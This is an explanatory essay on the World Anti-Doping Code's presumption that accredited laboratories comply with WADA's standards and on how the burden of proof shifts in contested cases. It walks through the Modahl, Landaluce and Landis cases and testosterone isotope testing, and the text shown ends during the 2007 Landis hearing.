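# Presumed laboratory compliance and the shifting burden of proof in contested doping results, and what it suggests for accredited AI evaluators

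## How a doping result is made and who must prove what

The presumption of laboratory compliance is a rule of evidence in the World Anti-Doping Code, the common rulebook for Olympic sport and many other sports. When an athlete disputes a laboratory's report of a banned substance in their urine, the panel hearing the case presumes that the laboratory followed the rules for its work, and the athlete has to show otherwise. The presumption covers only laboratories that the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) has approved. Sport has argued, case by case, for more than twenty years over how far to trust the laboratory and who must prove a mistake. Similar questions now arise about organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities, because a regulator or developer may act on their findings.

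WADA writes the Code, approves laboratories and monitors whether sports bodies comply. It adopted the first Code in 2003. It now updates the text every six years, according to *The 2027 Code Companion for Athletes* (2026), and the next version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Until then, WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* (2020) applies. Each country has a national anti-doping organisation that directs sample collection, manages results and runs hearings, and international sports federations have similar duties in their own sports. WADA calls all these bodies anti-doping organisations. An athlete who loses a first hearing can usually appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, an international tribunal for sporting disputes in Lausanne, Switzerland.

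Under the Code, athletes are responsible for any banned substance in their samples, whether or not they meant to take it or knew that they had. A laboratory's report of such a substance, which WADA calls an adverse analytical finding, can therefore be almost the whole case against an athlete. For most substances, any reported quantity is enough. For some, the amount must exceed a decision limit, a measured value above which the laboratory has to report a finding.

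### From the bottle to the report

The athlete provides urine in front of a collection officer, divides it between two bottles marked A and B, and seals both. The bottles carry a code number, and the paperwork sent to the laboratory leaves out the athlete's name. A separate set of rules, WADA's *International Standard for Testing*, governs this stage.

WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2026), or the Standard, governs what happens once the bottles reach the laboratory. Under this edition, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, staff record the delivery, inspect the bottles, give the sample an internal code and keep a chain of custody, a running record of who had the sample and what they did with it. If a seal is faulty or the numbers on the two bottles do not match, the laboratory must normally ask the organisation that ordered the test for written instructions. If no answer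 comes within seven days, the laboratory should report the sample as not analysed, though it may still choose to analyse it.

Analysts next take an aliquot, a small portion of the urine, from the A bottle and run an initial test, often called screening. They use it to check for signs of many substances and identify the samples that need further analysis. The laboratory generally need not allow for measurement uncertainty at this stage, and an irregularity in screening cannot invalidate a finding that the later confirmation adequately establishes.

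If a screen is suspicious, the laboratory runs a confirmation test on a fresh aliquot from the same A bottle. The confirmation method must distinguish the target substance from everything else in the urine at least as well as the screen does. Analysts run control samples alongside it, some with the substance and some without. Where a decision limit applies, they normally measure three aliquots and take the mean. A mean above the limit gives at least 95 per cent confidence that the true level exceeds the permitted threshold. For banned substances that the body also makes, such as testosterone, the laboratory may instead establish whether the substance came from outside the body. If a control fails or the result is inconclusive, the laboratory may repeat the confirmation. The earlier result then becomes void, and the laboratory must document why it repeated the test.

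At least two certifying scientists, the staff qualified to vouch for results, independently review the record before the laboratory reports anything. WADA tells them to look for evidence that would cast doubt on the finding, such as signs of contamination or of microbes breaking down a substance. The laboratory should ordinarily submit its report to WADA's database within 20 days of receiving the sample, but lateness does not invalidate the report.

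The athlete may then ask for analysis of the B bottle or waive it. The same laboratory does this analysis unless WADA approves an exception. The athlete and up to two representatives may watch staff open the bottle, take aliquots and reseal it. If none of them comes, an independent witness watches instead. Any witness who thinks the seal is broken can refuse to sign, and the laboratory must then stop and ask for instructions. If the B analysis does not confirm the A finding, the whole test counts as negative. WADA applies this rule even though it notes that a failed B analysis does not necessarily mean the A result was wrong, because a substance can degrade in storage.

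WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2004), the edition in force when the American cyclist Floyd Landis tested positive in 2006, also required a different analyst for the B procedure. The people who had analysed the A sample could still set up the instruments and verify the results. A second analysis is good protection against a mislabelled tube or a contaminated aliquot, but much weaker protection against a faulty method, since the same laboratory may well repeat its mistake.

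### Two layers of approval

Two separate bodies examine an accredited laboratory. An accreditation body, usually a national one, first assesses the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the general international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. The laboratory needs this approval before WADA will grant its own.

WADA's examination is specific to doping. Under the 2027 rules, a candidate laboratory must analyse at least ten blind samples, whose contents WADA knows and the laboratory does not, before it can enter a probationary period. It must then analyse at least fifteen more over about a year, and another fifteen in a final test. WADA also inspects the premises. After accreditation, WADA continues to send blind samples. To stay in practice, the laboratory must also analyse at least 3,000 samples a year for anti-doping bodies, up from a minimum of 1,500 in 2004.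 In its first year, a newly accredited laboratory must get a second opinion from another laboratory before it reports an adverse analytical finding.

Laboratories must comply with the Standard, which includes Technical Documents that give detailed instructions on single subjects, such as how to keep the chain of custody or how to identify a substance by mass spectrometry. A laboratory commits a departure if it fails to meet any requirement in these texts. WADA also issues guidelines and sends laboratories confidential technical notes, but following those is optional.

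WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2021), like the editions before and after it, treats compliance with the Standard as enough to conclude that the laboratory performed the procedures properly, even if another standard or practice requires something different. An expert who testifies only that hospital laboratories take more care, or that a better technique exists, has therefore not identified a departure from the Standard.

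Laboratories also write their own procedures, often in much finer detail, and breaking one can indirectly count as a departure from the Standard. Since at least 2004, WADA has left any aspect of testing that the Standard does not specifically discuss to ISO/IEC 17025, under which a laboratory is expected to document its methods and follow them. The 2027 edition of the Standard also contains more direct links. A laboratory may apply only validated procedures documented in its own management system, must write WADA's requirements into those procedures, and must record any significant deviation from them.

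Suppose a laboratory's manual tells analysts to check an instrument before each batch, and one analyst skips the check. The athlete can argue that the laboratory departed from the Standard because the analyst did not follow the documented procedure. This argument is reasonable but might fail. Laboratories must record significant deviations, which implies that some will occur, so a laboratory that recorded and explained the skipped check can reply that it did what WADA requires.

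### What the presumption does

A legal presumption requires a tribunal to treat one fact as true once somebody has shown another. Courts in many countries, for example, presume that a person who has been missing for seven years is dead. In a doping case, the tribunal presumes that the laboratory followed the Standard if WADA has accredited it.

A presumption's effect depends on which burden it shifts. Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, the duty to put forward some evidence on a point, from the burden of persuasion, the duty to convince the tribunal. The party with the burden of persuasion loses the point if the tribunal is undecided. Some presumptions shift only the burden of production and no longer apply once the other side offers credible evidence. The presumption of compliance also shifts the burden of persuasion, so an athlete must persuade the panel that a departure took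 place, and raising a fair question about the laboratory's work is not enough.

The Code uses two standards of proof:

- Balance of probability: the fact is more likely than not.
- Comfortable satisfaction: more than a balance of probability and less than proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

WADA compares the comfortable satisfaction standard to the one most countries apply to professional misconduct, and panels must bear in mind how serious the allegation is.

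The anti-doping organisation carries the overall burden of proving a violation, to the panel's comfortable satisfaction. It begins by filing the laboratory's report. The report is sufficient proof if the B analysis confirmed the A finding, or if the athlete waived the B analysis and nobody carried it out. The panel presumes that the laboratory obeyed the Standard, so the organisation does not have to prove it.

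The athlete may then try to prove a departure, on the balance of probability. Under the first version of the rule, which governed the Landis case, a departure was enough to shift the burden. Since 2009 the athlete has also had to show that the departure could reasonably have caused the finding. A comment in WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) describes the standard for this second showing as "somewhat lower" than balance of probability. If the athlete succeeds, the burden shifts back to the organisation, which must prove, again to the panel's comfortable satisfaction, that the departure did not cause the finding. If an athlete claims that the test itself is unsound, a separate presumption of scientific validity applies.

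Without the presumption, an anti-doping organisation might have to prove every routine step afresh at every hearing, even though accredited laboratories handle thousands of samples a year under repeated outside checks. But most of the evidence of a departure is in the laboratory's own files. The athlete can obtain a documentation package, the record that supports the finding, but only through the anti-doping organisation or WADA, and a Technical Document limits what goes into it. If the method falls within the laboratory's ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation, WADA does not require the laboratory to hand over its validation studies or its scores on the blind samples. The laboratory also may not give expert testimony directly to the athlete or the athlete's lawyers.

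### When the evidence is evenly balanced

In a hypothetical case, a runner's A sample tests positive for a steroid, and she waives the B analysis. The Standard requires new tubes for confirmation aliquots, but she claims that the analyst reused a tube that had held another athlete's urine. Two equally credible experts read the laboratory's ambiguous log in opposite ways, and the panel finds it equally likely that the tube was new or reused. The parties agree on everything else.

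With the presumption in place, the runner loses, because she had to show that reuse was more likely than not and even odds fall just short. Without the presumption, the organisation would have to prove to the panel's comfortable satisfaction that the tube was new. Even odds fall well short of that standard, so the runner would win on the same log and testimony.

Exact ties are rare, but the presumption also changes the outcome of other cases. The Code sets no percentage for comfortable satisfaction, but suppose a panel would want to be 75 per cent sure. In any case of this kind where the panel puts the chance of a new tube at 50 per cent or more but below 75, the athlete loses with the presumption and would win without it.

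Suppose a stock record then turns up that suggests nobody opened a new box of tubes that day, and the panel now thinks reuse 60 per cent likely. The runner has proved a departure, and a dirty tube could reasonably have produced a positive result. The organisation must now prove that the tube did not cause this one, perhaps by showing that the urine previously in it contained no steroid. If the evidence on that point is evenly balanced, the organisation loses.

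## The first version of the rule, 2003 to 2006

Before the Code, each sport had its own rules for disputed laboratory results, and the outcome of a case could depend on which federation or court heard it.

On 18 June 1994 the British 800-metre runner Diane Modahl gave a urine sample at a meeting in Lisbon, and the city's doping laboratory reported an abnormal level of testosterone. Laboratories judge testosterone partly by the T/E ratio, its ratio to epitestosterone, a closely related steroid that the body also makes. A normal ratio is about 1 to 1. The Independent's *Modahl's future bleak as ban is upheld* put hers at 42 to 1. Her defence mainly challenged how the laboratory had handled and analysed the sample, and her advisers complained that they had not received all the evidence from Lisbon. In December 1994 a five-member committee of the British Athletic Federation considered whether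 the urine had degraded and found against her, and she received a four-year ban.

A three-member appeal panel cleared Modahl in 1995. The Independent's *Modahl ruling casts doubt on drug tests* quoted the panel as saying there was a possibility "which cannot be ignored" that bacteria had produced extra testosterone in her samples, which had been stored without refrigeration. The panel did not find that bacteria had caused the result, but the possibility raised enough reasonable doubt to clear her. Modahl said the urine had stood in a room near the stadium for at least 40 hours. A later account by the British arbitration body Sport Resolutions, *Diane Modahl MBE and Vicente Modahl heartened by legacy*, put it at 72 hours, with temperatures outside reaching 35°C.

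The world athletics federation cleared Modahl as well, in March 1996. By then Simon Gaskell, a professor in Manchester, had used her samples to confirm that warm storage can sharply increase testosterone, according to The Independent's *Modahl claims 'historic' victory*. The world federation also found that the Lisbon laboratory had not done the extra analysis needed to settle the question. The laboratory's scientific director replied, in The Independent's *Lisbon officials defend actions* (1996), that his staff had "rigorously followed regulations". Modahl later sued the British federation and lost. Sport Resolutions blames that lawsuit for her bankruptcy and the British federation's collapse.

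Swimmers had much less scope to contest a laboratory's results. Four young Chinese swimmers tested positive for a diuretic in January 1998, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 98/208 N., J., Y., W. / FINA* (1998) sets out the rules they faced. The international swimming federation, FINA, treated an accredited laboratory's results as "conclusively" correct. An athlete could offer evidence against the laboratory's custody of the sample, but a departure from procedure could invalidate a finding only if it cast "genuine doubt" on its reliability. In 1999 FINA let athletes contest the analysis too, but it kept the test of genuine doubt.

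A New Zealand swimmer's case shows how much the choice of rule could matter. In the southern summer of 1999, customs officers held his unfrozen samples for two weeks because the paperwork was missing. The Sydney laboratory then found traces of the steroid nandrolone, and the same analyst tested both the A and the B sample. New Zealand's Court of Appeal held that the delay barred the national drug agency from relying on the result. It based this on the wording of the national statute and declined to consider whether the urine had deteriorated. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2001/A/337 B. / FINA* (2002) examined the science, which the New Zealand judges had not considered, and found that the swimmer had committed a doping offence.

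By then, WADA was writing common rules and taking over the accreditation of doping laboratories from the International Olympic Committee. An expert group drafted the first Standard, and from November 2002 WADA sent versions to laboratories, governments and sports bodies for comment. In the 2004 edition, WADA quoted the new presumption without explaining it, but said the Standard as a whole was meant to produce valid results and evidence, and uniform reporting from every accredited laboratory. The presumption probably had a similar purpose, so that panels everywhere would compare a laboratory's work with the same text and divide the burden of proof in the same way.

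### The text of Article 3.2.1

The 2003 article begins by requiring a panel to presume that an accredited laboratory followed the Standard in both its analysis and its "custodial procedures", which included the handling of the bottles. The Code's presumption was narrower than FINA's, because FINA had presumed that the results themselves were correct.

An athlete could rebut the presumption "by establishing that a departure from the International Standard occurred". The article set no minimum for how serious the departure had to be and did not require any link between the departure and the positive result, so even a late report was enough. On this point the Code was more favorable to athletes than FINA's earlier rule, which had required swimmers to show a departure that cast genuine doubt on the finding.

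Under the last sentence, an athlete who proves a departure shifts to the organisation "the burden to establish that such departure did not cause the Adverse Analytical Finding". A departure did not void the result by itself, because the organisation could still win by showing that the departure was harmless. But if neither side offered evidence about the cause, the athlete won.

Under the clause that made compliance with the Standard sufficient, an athlete could not prove a departure from it by pointing to better practice elsewhere. The drafters had consulted guidelines for forensic toxicology, American workplace drug testing and horse racing laboratories. They listed these texts as references but stated that none changed the Standard's requirements. Similarly, WADA did not let athletes use a hair or saliva test to counter a positive urine result.

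The clause spares panels from debating best practice in every case and gives laboratories in different countries the same requirements to meet. It also means that athletes bear the consequences of any weakness in the Standard. The cycling union copied the clause into its own rules, so it bound both panels that later heard Floyd Landis's case. The second panel held that bad laboratory practice does not necessarily rebut the presumption, as the association of national anti-doping organisations (ANADO) noted in *Legal Lessons from the Landis Decision* (2008).

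### The Landaluce case

Iñigo Landaluce, a Spanish professional cyclist, won the Critérium du Dauphiné Libéré, a week-long stage race in France, in June 2005. The French national laboratory at Châtenay-Malabry tested the urine sample he gave after the stage on 11 June and found a T/E ratio of 9.2, above the 4 at which WADA required further investigation. It also ran a carbon isotope test, which distinguishes synthetic testosterone from the body's own by comparing the carbon isotopes in a testosterone metabolite with those in a reference steroid from the same urine. WADA's technical document treated a difference of 3 parts per thousand or more as a sign of synthetic testosterone. The laboratory measured differences of 4.85 in the A sample and 4.76 in the B sample.

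A Spanish disciplinary committee acquitted Landaluce in May 2006. It considered the testing process incomplete and gave him the benefit of the doubt. The International Cycling Union (UCI) appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport and asked for a two-year ban. The court decided the case that December in *TAS 2006/A/1119 Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI) c. L. & Real Federación Española* (2006). The award is in French, and a blog published a rough translation as *Landaluce decision, machine engrish* (2006). Landaluce first argued that Spanish law kept the court from hearing the appeal. The panel rejected this, partly because national authorities might otherwise compete to have the most lenient law.

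The UCI's rules repeated Article 3.2.1, so Landaluce had to prove a departure. He alleged six. Four concerned the science, and his main expert on these was Douwe de Boer, a former director of the Lisbon laboratory. De Boer testified that:

- the file was too thin for another analyst to evaluate the work;
- the laboratory had put the uncertainty of its isotope measurement at 0.8, when it should have used 1.35;
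- it had not supplied information that he and the rider had requested;
- it should have measured three aliquots, or one aliquot three times.

The directors of the French and Swiss laboratories testified for the UCI and disputed his criticisms. Each time, the panel observed that the experts disagreed and concluded that Landaluce had not rebutted the presumption. It accepted that no precise method existed for the uncertainty figure and that the experts could not agree on a value. An organisation that had to prove the laboratory's compliance might have had trouble with that point, but under the Code the doubt counted against the rider.

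He did prove that the laboratory had missed its deadlines. It received the A sample on 14 June and should have reported within ten working days, but its report was dated 17 July. The B analysis was late too. The UCI admitted the delays and blamed the laboratory's workload, the complexity of the analysis and the summer holidays. The delays were a departure, so the burden shifted. But every expert at the hearing agreed that they had not affected the results, and the panel said the departure had a purely theoretical effect.

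The remaining allegation was that the laboratory had broken the different-analyst rule, which allowed anyone who had analysed the A sample only to set up instruments and verify results for the B sample. The laboratory's records showed that the B analyst had also dissolved material from the A sample in solvents, put it in a vial, evaporated it and injected it into an instrument. The panel's president questioned the Swiss director, who agreed that the rule barred any handling of the other sample. The French laboratory's director, Jacques de Ceaurriz, confirmed that the analyst had handled both samples and that this departed from the rule. He put the overlap at 10 per cent and said it came from sharing the workload between two people.

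The UCI now had to prove that the overlap had not caused the positive result, but it offered no evidence. In its written case it argued that a departure could not have caused the result unless somebody established that the analyst had made a mistake. This reversed the burden of proof, because the article required the UCI to rule out such a mistake rather than Landaluce to identify one. At the hearing the UCI only asserted that any departures were insignificant and had certainly not caused the result. The panel found that neither side had proved whether the overlap caused the result, so Landaluce won.

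The panel gave little weight to a 1998 decision against Chinese swimmers who had made a similar complaint about shared analysts. FINA's rules had been different, and the 1998 arbitrators were not persuaded that the analysts had done more than test control samples. The swimmers' representatives had also signed a statement that the laboratory followed the proper procedure.

### For and against the result

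The panel was divided on the shared analyst, and the majority set out the laboratories' objections to the rule. An analysis can take days and staff move between many tasks, so strict separation is awkward for a laboratory of 50 to 100 people and much harder for a smaller one. Analysts see only code numbers, so they cannot know whose urine they are testing. Laboratory directors had argued that nobody had shown the rule gave athletes any extra protection, and that it is almost impossible to prove that the same person's presence had no effect. The majority called this reasoning plausible. It still applied the rule because WADA had kept it after hearing the same complaints, and the panel had no discretion under its wording.

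There is a good case that Landaluce should have been banned. Two analyses had found almost the same isotope difference, both well past WADA's criterion. A slip by the analyst who worked on both could explain this only if it had distorted both samples by about the same amount. A fault in the method could do that, but changing the analyst would not have fixed it. Other riders had also lost to him in the race. And the laboratory had recorded and frankly admitted that the same analyst worked on both analyses, as the panel pointed out when it defended the staff's good faith. The laboratory might have won if it had been less honest and kept vaguer records.

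But the presumption had already relieved the UCI of proving that the laboratory worked properly, and because of it Landaluce had lost four arguments on points where qualified experts disagreed. It seems fair that the UCI should then have to answer for a breach he could prove, particularly of a rule meant to make the second analysis a more independent check on the first. An athlete cannot watch the A analysis or choose who performs it. The Code also holds athletes responsible for a banned substance however it got into their bodies, and it would be odd to be so strict with them while excusing the laboratory's breach because it was short of staff.

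The second argument is better on the facts of this case, mainly because the UCI hardly tried to show that the overlap was harmless. It had to satisfy the panel comfortably on that point, not exclude every conceivable error. It could have used the closeness of the two isotope readings, or asked an expert whether the laboratory's control samples ruled out contamination. The panel might not have accepted this evidence, and its remark about proving a negative suggests that it expected the task to be difficult. But the UCI lost without testing the point, so the decision does not establish that a shared analyst always clears the athlete. It does show that the 2003 wording did not require Landaluce to explain how the overlap could have produced synthetic testosterone in his urine.

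The majority added that it was not declaring Landaluce innocent. He had benefited from a formal rule, though one it considered fundamental. It said such outcomes were rare because disciplinary bodies knew how strict arbitrators were about procedure and dropped even very suspicious cases when a laboratory had broken the rules. The same kind of breach decided the American sprinter LaTasha Jenkins's case a year later.

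Floyd Landis had more immediate reasons to welcome the ruling. The laboratory at Châtenay-Malabry had also reported synthetic testosterone in his urine during the 2006 Tour de France. According to the NZ Herald, he said the laboratory's mistakes with Landaluce's samples strengthened his own case.

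## What the laboratory measured in Landis's urine

Landis gave the disputed sample at about 5.55 p.m. on 20 July 2006, after Stage 17 of the Tour de France, in Morzine. It travelled by courier, helicopter and private plane to the laboratory at Châtenay-Malabry, near Paris, which received it at 9.35 that evening. Landis won the Tour three days later. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Arbitration Award*, the 2007 decision of the panel that first heard his case, the laboratory reported an adverse analytical finding on the A sample on 25 July and on the B sample on 5 August. Two of Landis's lawyers attended the B analysis with Douwe de Boer, the expert who also testified for Landaluce.

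The laboratory reported that Landis's urine had a high T/E ratio and, based on the carbon isotope test, contained synthetic testosterone. The United States Anti-Doping Agency (USADA), which brought the case, relied mainly on the isotope result and cited the ratio as support, though either result alone could have proved a violation. Landis's seven other samples from the Tour passed the initial tests, so the laboratory did not run the isotope test on them at the time.

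### The T/E ratio

Epitestosterone is a useful baseline because it stays about the same when an athlete takes testosterone. The ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone therefore rises.

The laboratory measures both steroids with a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. Analysts first treat the steroids chemically to make them easier to analyse. The chromatograph then vaporises the extract, and a stream of gas carries it through a column, a thin tube several metres long with a coating on its inner wall. Some compounds interact with the coating more than others, so they take different times to come out, called their retention times. In the laboratory's screening test, epitestosterone took about 14.3 minutes and testosterone about 15.2.

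The mass spectrometer then gives the molecules an electric charge, which breaks many of them into fragments, and measures the mass of each charged piece, or ion, relative to its charge. Analysts recognise a particular compound by its diagnostic ion. For testosterone the laboratory used ion 432, which German Sport University Cologne's *Testosterone* describes as the molecular ion, meaning the whole treated molecule with a charge. Epitestosterone has the same atoms arranged slightly differently and produces the same ion, so analysts tell the two apart by retention time. The instrument plots the amount of the ion against time, and the ratio of the areas under the testosterone and epitestosterone peaks estimates T/E.

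A single ion is weak evidence of a compound's identity. Bruce Goldberger, a forensic toxicologist who testified for Landis, said that more than ten compounds produce ion 432 in abundance and that some of them are not steroids. If one of these left the column at the same time as testosterone, it would enlarge the testosterone peak. Checking several ions makes this mistake much less likely. WADA required three for a confirmation, and this requirement became the main issue in the dispute over the T/E result at the 2007 hearing.

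Some men have a natural ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone of 2 or 3, and a few have a higher one. WADA lowered the cut-off from 6 to 4 in 2005, according to *Detecting the abuse of testosterone and its precursors in sports urine tests* (Hatton, 2006). Landis's ratio was above 4, so the Paris laboratory confirmed it and ran the isotope test. Laboratories seldom ran that test without such a reason, because it took two days and cost as much as the entire screening of an A sample.

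Landis's A sample gave a ratio of 4.9 in the first screen. Something in the urine had interfered with the chemical treatment, so the laboratory later repeated the screen and got 5.1. It rejected its first attempt at confirmation because a control substance gave too weak a signal. The next attempt gave 11.4. Three confirmation tests on the B sample gave 10.9, 11.0 and 11.1.

These ratios are far above 4, but this kind of test cannot distinguish synthetic testosterone from the body's own. *Reporting and managing elevated testosterone/epitestosterone ratios* (Mareck, Geyer and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 63,510 samples that the Cologne laboratory analysed between 2005 and 2009. The ratio was above 4 in 1,442 of them, and only 80 of those, or 5.5 per cent, were positive in the isotope test. Some of the other athletes may still have doped, since the isotope test can miss a dose that has mostly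 left the body. Even so, a ratio above 4 was weak evidence of doping on its own, though it was a reason to look further.

### Carbon-13 in synthetic testosterone

Nearly all carbon atoms are carbon-12, but about 1.1 per cent are carbon-13, which has one more neutron. Plants differ in how much carbon-13 they take up, and soy and yams take up relatively little. Manufacturers make testosterone from steroids found in these plants, so their product is also low in carbon-13. The body makes testosterone from cholesterol, whose carbon comes from a mixed diet. Most diets include some maize, cane sugar or meat from maize-fed animals, all of which contain more carbon-13.

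Laboratories express the result as a delta value, which compares the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12 in the sample with the ratio in an international standard:

delta = (ratio in sample ÷ ratio in standard − 1) × 1,000

Hatton gives −23 as an example for natural testosterone and −30 for pharmaceutical testosterone, meaning that their ratios are 2.3 and 3 per cent lower than the standard's. The laboratory therefore has to detect a difference of less than 1 per cent in a ratio of roughly 1 to 90.

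Diet also shifts the delta value, so an unusual diet could make a natural steroid look somewhat synthetic. The comparison with a reference steroid from the same urine allows for this. The body breaks testosterone down into metabolites, and a dose of synthetic testosterone makes their delta values more negative. It doesn't do this to reference steroids, which the body makes by a separate route. Diet affects both groups, so subtracting the reference steroid's delta value from the metabolite's removes most of the effect of diet. The result is called the delta-delta value. If a metabolite has a delta value of −28 and the reference steroid −22, the delta-delta value is −6.

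### From urine to measurement

Analysts first remove substances that could interfere with the measurement and then divide the extract into three fractions. Each fraction contains only a few of the steroids they need, which makes it easier to keep the peaks apart:

- the first contains a reference steroid, 11-ketoetiocholanolone;
- the second contains two metabolites, androsterone and etiocholanolone;
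- the third contains two more metabolites, 5-alpha-androstanediol and 5-beta-androstanediol, and another reference steroid, pregnanediol.

They also add a known compound to every fraction as a time marker.

Each fraction must then go through two instruments. The first is a gas chromatograph with an ordinary mass spectrometer, which identifies the steroids. In the second, a furnace after the column burns each steroid to carbon dioxide, and a detector measures how much of the gas has a mass of 44, 45 or 46. Molecules of mass 44 contain carbon-12, and most molecules of mass 45 contain carbon-13. The measurement at 46 helps the software correct for heavier forms of oxygen.

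By this stage every steroid has become the same gas, so the second instrument gives a carbon reading for each peak but cannot identify the steroid that produced it. Analysts must identify the steroid from the first instrument's results. If they choose the wrong peak, they assign an accurate reading to the wrong steroid.

Retention times do not transfer directly from one instrument to the other. Thomas Brenna, a Cornell professor who testified for USADA, explained that the furnace and its tubing add the same delay to every compound. In the 2007 panel's example, a steroid that takes 10 minutes and a time marker that takes 5 have a ratio of 2. If the furnace adds a minute to each, the times become 11 and 6, and the ratio falls to 1.83. The laboratory had also heated the two columns on different schedules, so a run took 25 minutes on one instrument and 45 on the other.

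The laboratory's analysts instead compared the order and relative heights of the peaks on the two instruments. They also checked the retention times on the second instrument against those for the same steroids in a control urine. Landis's experts called the visual comparison unscientific, and one of them, Wolfram Meier-Augenstein, said he could not identify the relevant peaks from the retention times. Both panels accepted the laboratory's method.

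### The four values

The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Floyd Landis v. USADA* (2008), the decision on Landis's appeal, gives these delta-delta values in parts per thousand:

| Metabolite | Reference steroid | A sample | B sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etiocholanolone | 11-ketoetiocholanolone | −2.58 | −2.02 |
| Androsterone | 11-ketoetiocholanolone | −3.99 | −3.15 |
| 5-alpha-androstanediol | Pregnanediol | −6.14 | −6.39 |
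| 5-beta-androstanediol | Pregnanediol | −2.15 | −2.65 |

The 2007 award gives the B value for androsterone as −3.51 instead of −3.15. One of the two panels probably transposed the digits, but the outcome is the same with either figure.

The minus signs mean that the metabolites had less carbon-13 than the reference steroids. WADA's limit of 3.0 applied only to the size of the gap. The laboratory estimated its measurement uncertainty at 0.8 from 30 analyses of the same pool of urine over seven months. It added this to the limit in the athlete's favour, so a gap had to exceed 3.8.

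Etiocholanolone and 5-beta-androstanediol were below 3.0 in both samples. Androsterone exceeded 3.8 in the A sample, by 0.19, but not in the B sample. Only 5-alpha-androstanediol exceeded 3.8 in both, by 2.34 in the A sample and 2.59 in the B sample.

The finding therefore rested on one metabolite, but its values were well above the limit of 3.0. An accreditation document had listed the uncertainty as 20 per cent, which the laboratory said was a mistake. Subtracting 20 per cent from the two 5-alpha values leaves 4.91 and 5.11, both still above the limit. Subtracting 1.35, the uncertainty de Boer had proposed for Landaluce's results, leaves 4.79 and 5.04. The A result would have fallen to the limit only if the uncertainty had been 3.14, nearly four times the laboratory's figure.

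Even a result far outside the random error could come from a fault that shifts every reading the same way. The control urine, from people who had not doped, is better evidence on whether there was such a fault. The laboratory originally measured a 5-alpha gap of about 1.6 in it, well short of Landis's 6, although one automatic method of reprocessing the raw data in 2007 also put the control above 3. Bacterial contamination, which had helped to clear Modahl, was not a plausible explanation either. *The International Antidoping System and Why It Works* (Bowers, 2009) notes that bacteria do not affect the isotope test. Bowers worked for USADA and had observed the reprocessing for it, but arbitrators had reached the same view in earlier cases.

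### One metabolite out of four

WADA's criterion required a gap of 3 between a reference steroid and only one metabolite. The reference steroid shows roughly how much carbon-13 the body's own steroids contain. If a testosterone metabolite contains far less, some of its carbon probably came from another source, and a normal reading for a different metabolite does not explain the low one.

A metabolite in urine can be a mixture of natural and synthetic material. On Hatton's example values, pure synthetic material would differ from the natural value by 7, and an equal mixture by 3.5. If natural differences between steroids are ignored, about 88 per cent of the 5-alpha-androstanediol in Landis's A sample would have come from a synthetic product, but only about 31 per cent of the 5-beta-androstanediol. The two steroids differ only in the position of one hydrogen atom.

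John Amory, a physician at the University of Washington who testified for Landis, thought this pattern did not fit what scientists knew about testosterone. All four metabolites come from the same testosterone, so he expected a synthetic dose to make their values rise and fall together. Landis's lawyers added that other laboratories, including the Olympic laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had required at least two metabolites to exceed the limit for a positive result.

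USADA replied that people break testosterone down differently, with some favouring one chemical route over another. The pattern can also depend on the dose, how the athlete took it and how long ago. USADA said doping studies had found people who tested positive in only one metabolite. It relied on two steroid specialists, Cedric Shackleton and a Dr Clark, who had reviewed the steroid profiles of many athletes. Amory worked mainly on testosterone in blood and had looked at only two cases involving steroids in urine. His conclusions also came from data on oral and other forms of testosterone, and did not cover gels or combinations of products.

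Landis's own results give some support to USADA's reply. Androsterone and 5-alpha-androstanediol come from the 5-alpha branch of the breakdown process, and etiocholanolone and 5-beta-androstanediol come from the 5-beta branch. In both samples, each steroid from the 5-alpha branch showed a larger gap than its counterpart from the 5-beta branch. A random error in one peak would not explain that pattern, but a dose broken down mostly through the 5-alpha branch would.

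A later experiment at the UCLA laboratory helps both sides. Ahrens and Butch, in *Preliminary data from steroid administration studies for establishing local IRMS Δδ13C threshold*, divided twelve healthy men into three groups of four. For three days, one group wore testosterone patches, another swallowed testosterone and the third swallowed DHEA, a steroid that the body can turn into testosterone. Among the men with patches, 5-alpha-androstanediol responded most and stayed above 3 for up to 48 hours after the last dose, while androsterone and etiocholanolone changed less. With oral testosterone, 5-beta-androstanediol was the most sensitive marker. How testosterone is taken can therefore make one metabolite stand out, contrary to Amory's expectation.

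But even before the men took anything, their 5-alpha gap was larger than the gaps for the other steroids by nearly 2. If the same was true of Landis, a single limit of 3 gave him less protection on this metabolite than on the others. That could matter a great deal to an athlete with a gap of 3.9, but it matters much less at 6.14, because subtracting 2 still leaves more than 4. The groups were also very small, and nobody established at the hearings what kind of product Landis had allegedly used. The experiment therefore makes his pattern plausible but cannot show that it was typical.

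Two positive metabolites would still have been stronger evidence than one. Bowers, defending doping tests against a statistician's criticism, argued that detecting several metabolites greatly strengthens the case that an athlete used a banned substance. Landis also pointed to an inconsistency in the laboratory's rules. It could accept a control run in which one of the four compounds gave a wrong reading, yet one positive metabolite out of four was enough to report an athlete. The objection is fair in principle, but on the days in question all four steroids in the control mixture were within the accepted range.

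UCLA's stricter practice was of little legal help to Landis, because WADA's criterion was part of the Standard. He also argued that the Paris laboratory had never validated the one-metabolite rule. The 2008 panel answered that the Standard required a laboratory to validate its methods, but not the criteria for a positive result. The panel found the evidence about different forms of testosterone inconclusive and declined to conclude from Amory's testimony that the results contradicted known science.

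## The 2007 Landis hearing

Landis's first hearing ran from 14 to 23 May 2007 in a law school courtroom in Malibu, California. He chose a public hearing, and it was streamed live on the internet. USADA nominated the Canadian law professor Richard McLaren as an arbitrator, and Landis nominated the American lawyer Christopher Campbell. They could not agree on a chairman, so the American Arbitration Association, which administered the case, appointed Patrice Brunet. On 20 September Brunet and McLaren ruled against Landis, and Campbell dissented. The majority disqualified Landis from the 2006 Tour and banned him for two years from 30 January 2007, when he had formally agreed not to race.

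The UCI's rules governed the case, and their Article 18 repeated the presumption in the 2003 Code. If the burden shifted, USADA had to prove that a departure was harmless, which the majority said could be "an onerous requirement". Landis proved three departures, and USADA had an adequate answer to two of them.

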